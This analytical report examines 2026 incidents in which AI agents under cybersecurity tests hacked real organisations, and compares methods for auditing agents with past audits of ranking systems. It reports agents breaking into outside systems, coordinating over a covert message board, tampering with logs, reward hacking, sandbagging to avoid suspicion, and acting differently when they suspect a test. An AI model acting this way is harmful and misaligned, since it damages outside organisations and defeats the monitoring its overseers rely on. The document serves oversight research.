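| Anthropic: three incidents | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July | 3–4 months | 3–4 months |
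| Anthropic: a fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | About 7 months | Up to 8 months |
| Google: three breaches | May | Late July | By 18 September | 2–3 months | Up to 4 months |
| Meta: one breach | Unknown | Unknown | By 5 August | Unknown | Unknown |

Nearly all these discoveries trace back to one victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. That prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its tests on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, identified three incidents the next day, and on 27 July told Irregular, the outside company whose test environment was involved.

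Irregular notified other developers in late July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its breach on 5 August, after a news site had revealed it, and that Irregular attributed the breach to the fault that Anthropic had found. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its three breaches on 18 September, also after a newspaper had revealed them. Google had contacted the affected organisations, but the public did not learn of the breaches until about seven weeks after Irregular notified the developers.

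The organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not help find the problem, and the two that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. Without the attack on Hugging Face, these incidents might still be undiscovered, and developers that haven't searched their records may have undiscovered incidents of their own. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, did an initial scan of its own records and found no sign of agents hacking anyone.

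### The belief that the tests were sealed

Anthropic told its models in their instructions that they had no internet access. This was false, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew it. Anthropic had the transcripts that could have revealed the error, and staff found suspicious ones on the first day they looked.

This is close to what we would expect if presumed neutrality had delayed detection, except that the developer presumed isolation rather than fairness. The evidence is also better than in the hospital case, because the developer wrote its mistaken belief into the test, whereas nobody knows what the hospital managers thought about the risk score.

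The belief wasn't the only cause. When two companies share a test, each can assume the other has checked it. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards.

The incidents were also rare. The three that Anthropic found in July involved six runs out of 141,006. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the size of the sample. If reviewers picked runs at random, their chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

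1% of runs reviewed: 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

10% of runs reviewed: 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

Even the July search was too narrow. It covered runs in which staff thought a model could have had internet access, but the AI agent helping with the search missed a batch that also had it. Staff found that batch, which contained the January incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found no other cases as serious.

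Anthropic now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since an instruction still applies if the isolation fails.

The belief that the models were isolated from the internet explains why nobody looked, but it doesn't explain everything the models did. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions online.

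### Warnings that OpenAI's staff didn't connect

OpenAI's delay had a different cause, because some of its staff had seen the agents' isolation fail. During training in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and found a way onto the internet. An internal team observed both in late May.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. A week later the agents generated so much activity that the store stopped working. OpenAI opened a security investigation and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. It then resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again.

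The leaders handling the July response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to an earlier response. This looks more like St George's after 1984 than like the hospital, because people had the evidence but it didn't lead to action. However, OpenAI doesn't describe any manager telling people to keep quiet.

The message board was an emergent strategy. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe systems outside the agents' tasks had both become more common over a training run. Some of the probing had earned rewards, which taught the model to do more of it. The company found this by rechecking the training records with monitors it had improved after the breach.

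It had also overlooked how many of the test's tasks might be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board at the time of the breach. Agents that couldn't finish a task rarely gave up, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems.

### How closely people watch agents

Nobody approved the agents' actions one by one in these tests. People can do so in everyday use, but they do it less as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions.

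Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a sensible use of their time, but it works only if mistakes are visible. It is unclear from these figures how much of the change comes from experience, because people who keep using an agent may have trusted it more from the start.

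Automation bias is one risk, but reviewers can also be too skeptical of warnings. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer. During a month-long freeze that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults, such as tasks that didn't work or that a model could cheat on.

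Adding agents doesn't necessarily add scrutiny. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

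OpenAI's agents had no such lead. One wrote that the task didn't authorise harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. California's law on frontier AI has applied since January 2026.

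| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

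New York's law, which sets a limit of 72 hours, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so any deadline for Anthropic's January case would have started in August. The rules can shorten the time between a company discovering an incident and a regulator learning of it, but they would not have shortened the seven months before Anthropic's discovery. They also don't guarantee that the public will find out, since the reports go to the authorities.

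Some of the incidents may not have qualified under California's definition, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, along with models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A model that enters a company's database and injures nobody could fall outside it. But prosecutors have other powers, and in August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

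### What logs change, and what they don't

Agents leave a step-by-step record, which gives investigators an advantage over people who study ranking systems. Hosseinmardi and colleagues couldn't go back and test YouTube as it was before 2019, but Anthropic could search January's transcripts in August. A single transcript can also prove that an agent broke into something, while one person's feed provides almost no evidence of whether a ranking system is skewed.

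Investigators can misread a log. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written about their beliefs.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the transcript. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's written reasoning could mislead software as well as people. A new monitor that Anthropic tried on the transcript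 treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true and would have missed the incident.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. A reviewer searching only for models that mistook reality for a simulation would have missed this case.

Logs can also be incomplete. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside inquiry into the OpenAI breach, for which the three investigators spent six days on the company's premises. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make their cheating count. As with a platform's internal data, outsiders generally see an agent's logs only if the developer lets them.

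Agents can also do harm faster than ranking systems, which can do it at a steady rate for years. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the message board within a week, and they found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, or one every 12 seconds. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 18 eight-hour days to review them. When detection takes nine days, an agent can do all its damage before anyone notices.

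Agents also work in more varied settings than algorithms that rank feeds or run ad auctions, so testers are less likely to have tried the setting where a problem appears. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since built one. In this simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the result doesn't show how they would behave on a real network.

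## Tests of monitoring for AI agents: which audit methods carry over

Most methods that exposed harmful ranking systems were comparisons, and researchers have begun to use similar comparisons to test AI agents and the language models that run them. The table lists five practices from the ranking cases and their nearest counterparts in tests of AI agents.

| Practice | Ranking systems | AI agents |
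|---|---|---|
| Paired test that changes one feature | Paired ads exposed skewed delivery of job ads on Facebook | Change one sentence or one belief and compare behaviour |
| Comparison group without the new system | Twitter's holdout group revealed the political skew of its ranked feed | Give the old and new models the same conversations |
| Outcome measure independent of the objective | Counts of illnesses exposed the bias in a health-risk score | Check how an agent completed a task, not just whether it did |
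| Outside access | Regulators used Google's records to prove favouritism | Give auditors the model's internals, training data or logs |
| Recorded response to insiders' warnings | Missing at St George's, where a manager silenced a warning in 1984 | Log each warning with a decision and a reason |

The evidence is strongest for paired tests. For recorded responses to warnings there is hardly any.

### Paired tests

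The simplest paired test of a language model changes one sentence in a prompt. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of five factors, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, each described as either low or high. Every model rated each scenario ten times, then rated the same scenarios with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

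Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest influence on ratings for 17 of the 20 models, but civilian victims had the largest influence for 12 models once the sentence was included. This shift happened mostly because models gave less weight to success, since the average weight on civilian victims hardly changed after Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of ratings.

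The added sentence may have worked partly as a hint about which answer to give. The experiment can't separate the effect of the word "tested" from that of "human values", and rating an imaginary war is very different from acting as an agent. But it shows a problem with copying the paired-ad method, because a language model may work out why a prompt mentions a test and answer accordingly. Facebook's delivery software doesn't work out why someone bought two similar ads.

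#### Changing what a model believes

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing the model's beliefs instead of its prompt. They wanted to know whether a model whose work is scored by an automated grader during training learns to do what its developer wants or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. They call the second reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

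The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what the grader and users liked but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy's code followed the preference its documents attributed to the grader, the model was seeking reward.

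An earlier version of the test, which planted a belief about only one party, didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too. Giving two parties opposing preferences removed this ambiguity. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party for each model.

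They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
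|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as after it learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It mostly stopped breaking its promise when it learned that the grader preferred honesty, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would score well.

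This test is the closest counterpart to the paired ads, and it improves on them in one way by measuring what a model is trying to do, not only what it does. The results cover unfinished versions of one model on coding tasks, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The test can also fail if the model recognises it. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognising a conflict between grader and user as a test, and one model sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that. Anyone with a few tens of dollars could buy two ads, but running this test requires retraining the model.

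### Comparison groups

An AI developer could withhold a new model from some customers, as Twitter withheld its ranked feed from some users, but the best published experiment instead compares models on the same conversations.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested unreleased models on real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers took conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

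For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at what happened after release. Across releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour. Compared with the simple guess that nothing would change, the replay method did better for only 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but these included eight of the 11 whose rates changed substantially.

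The replay also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly.

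Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they change files and contact other services, which an unreleased model can't safely do on live systems. Researchers used another model to simulate the responses an agent's tools would have given. At first, a model asked to tell real from simulated work chose the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool responses, among other aids, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

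Unlike a holdout group, the replay keeps the user's side of the conversation fixed and examines one reply, so even with better software it can't show how months with a new model change the people who use it. In the trial on X, for example, people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following different accounts. The replay is also likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

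### Measures the agent isn't trying to raise

The health-risk score looked accurate when compared with patients' costs, and researchers found the problem by comparing it with patients' illnesses instead. An agent's objective is usually to complete a task, and an auditor can check independently how it did so.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor that searches its test records for cheating and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. This check gives an estimate of how much cheating the monitor misses. For example, if it catches 80% of the known examples and finds 40 cases in 1,000 runs, the true number is about 50, assuming that undiscovered cheating resembles the known examples. AISI treats its own counts as lower bounds. In one case that would have been scored simply as a failure, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing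 systems after staff had accidentally made its task impossible.

The comparison was easier to trust in the hospital because a patient's blood pressure doesn't change in response to an audit, whereas an AI agent can alter the evidence. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An auditor who looked only for implausibly good results would have missed it.

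A measure also stops being independent once a developer trains a model on it. User ratings of ChatGPT became a poor check on flattery after OpenAI used them as a reward, and a monitor for cheating could become unreliable in the same way if it were used in training.

### Outside access

#### The hidden-objectives audit

The best-known test of what auditors need is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to have a secret aim, then asked other researchers to find it.

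Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, for example by adding chocolate where it didn't belong. The model also exploited the few flaws they had left out of this second stage. It had therefore learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models rated highly, rather than just a list of habits. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim.

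Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and all three found the hidden objective within the three days allowed. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, used software that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and tricked the model into revealing information. One trick was to make it write the user's next message instead of its own, because it had been trained to keep the secret mainly in its own replies.

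This is weaker support for giving auditors deep access than it appears, because there were only four teams and the one that failed might have failed even with that access. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. Auditors won't find such a description when a developer has created a harmful objective by accident.

#### Automated auditors

Later researchers have replaced the human teams with AI agents, so they can repeat an audit many times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained half of the models on documents about the behaviour and half on example conversations. They also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

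The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
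| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many openings that the model must continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many pieces of raw text to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model wrote the varied prompts. None of those tools looks inside the model being audited, yet they did better than every tool that does. In the hidden-objectives audit, by contrast, the team without the weights failed. The difference may come from how well the auditor uses the evidence a tool produces. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often ignored a tool or couldn't separate its clues from noise, and human experts might learn more from the same internals. The successful tools also need a form of access that ordinary chat products don't offer.

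The auditor's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. When it could give them raw text to continue, it succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Raw text helped little on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. Marks and colleagues had also used documents for training, so their three successful teams may have faced one of the easier kinds of secret to find.

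#### Who gets in

Outsiders can do some of this testing with public data, without a developer's cooperation. Williams and colleagues repeated their replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

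For anything deeper, auditors need the developer to invite them. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without sending it to AISI, which it had not done before. Even auditors who receive the finished model may be too late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends placing outside evaluators within AI companies, partly because a released model may show no trace of behaviour that was detectable halfway through training.

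### Warnings from insiders

AI companies have mishandled warnings much as St George's and Facebook did. OpenAI, for example, released its flattering ChatGPT update despite its testers' unease.

The remedy would be to require someone to record each warning, decide what to do, and give a reason. No experiment seems to have tested whether this works in an AI company. The case for it rests on past warnings that led to no action, which can't show that written records would have changed the outcome. A manager who is willing to silence a junior colleague can also meet the requirement by writing that no action is needed.

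OpenAI's replay study is a partial model because the researchers made numerical predictions in advance and then published the 21-fold miss. A company could do the same with warnings, recording how likely each one seemed and later counting how many proved right. It could also check its procedure by planting a realistic false alarm and measuring how long it took to reach someone with the power to stop a test.

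### Models that suspect a test

A language model can recognise a test by itself, which affects every practice that relies on observing its behaviour. With a recommender, people would have to arrange any response to an audit. For example, Facebook could have recognised researchers' ads, and companies can change a feed while a study runs.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was asked to classify 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. The score is the probability that a model can pick out the test when given one random record of each kind, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best.

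Standard tests may be even easier for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9–100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It mistook replayed conversations for real ones far more often, because they had begun as real conversations.

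These experiments asked the models directly. A model at work might never ask itself whether it is being evaluated, but recent ones often do. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes the general trend. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). This doesn't mean the model believed it was, and a careful agent might reasonably consider the possibility in an odd situation.

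Anthropic's own measurement is more relevant. The company used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such cases in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

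That missing information determines how useful a pre-release test is. Suppose a model classifies 96% of test runs but only 5% of real runs as likely tests, and does harm in 1% of the runs it classifies as likely tests and 20% of the others.

Harm in tests: 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

Harm in real use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 19%

The test understates the harm by a factor of about eleven. The two figures would match if the model did harm equally often whether or not it suspected a test.

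#### Which way the error runs

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Hobbhahn (2025), the head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Chupilkin's war ratings moved in the same direction.

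Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a study of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to nearly zero when the researchers made the setting more realistic and gave the agents fewer nudges to misbehave. The nudges may have caused much of the original sabotage. A model may also do things in an apparent simulation that it would avoid if it thought real people were involved.

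*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of AISI's security tests. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

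Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model can recognise the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. The lower rate of attacks could be due to improved training or greater awareness of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

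#### Making tests harder to recognise

More realistic tests partly address the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model, Beam, mentions being tested in its developer's safety evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar, except for attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. This shows that a safety test needn't be obvious, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

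Making a simulation more realistic can remove only some of the clues that it is a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. A model can recognize such a test from a flaw in the simulation, like a file that no real company would have, or from the task itself. Better simulation fixes the first problem, but a tempting opportunity to sabotage safety research may look like a test however realistic the simulation is.

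### The case that agents are easier to audit

Developers of AI agents can use audit methods that outside auditors of feeds never had. They can search complete records, as Anthropic did after its security incidents. They can also rerun the same model in the same situation with one detail changed, and examine what happens inside the model.

Examining models' internals has already revealed things that their behaviour didn't. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of reasoning about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is good evidence that the representation affected what the model did.

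*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what it is doing. In May 2026, Taylor had given a fairly favourable personal view of oversight, saying that when researchers build a model with a hidden goal it knows about, other researchers can usually find that goal. But Taylor added that today's auditors may be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what more capable models will require.

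The comparison with feeds also makes AI developers look a little better than it should. Facebook and Twitter had complete logs of their own systems and could run any experiment, yet the worst delays came before anyone thought to look or after staff had seen the results. Even Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed one of its incidents. Logs and internals make a developer's audit more powerful, but outsiders can use them only if the developer agrees. Apollo Research (2026) warns that more capable models will probably also be better at hiding that they recognise a test, which would leave outsiders who can only observe behaviour with less evidence.
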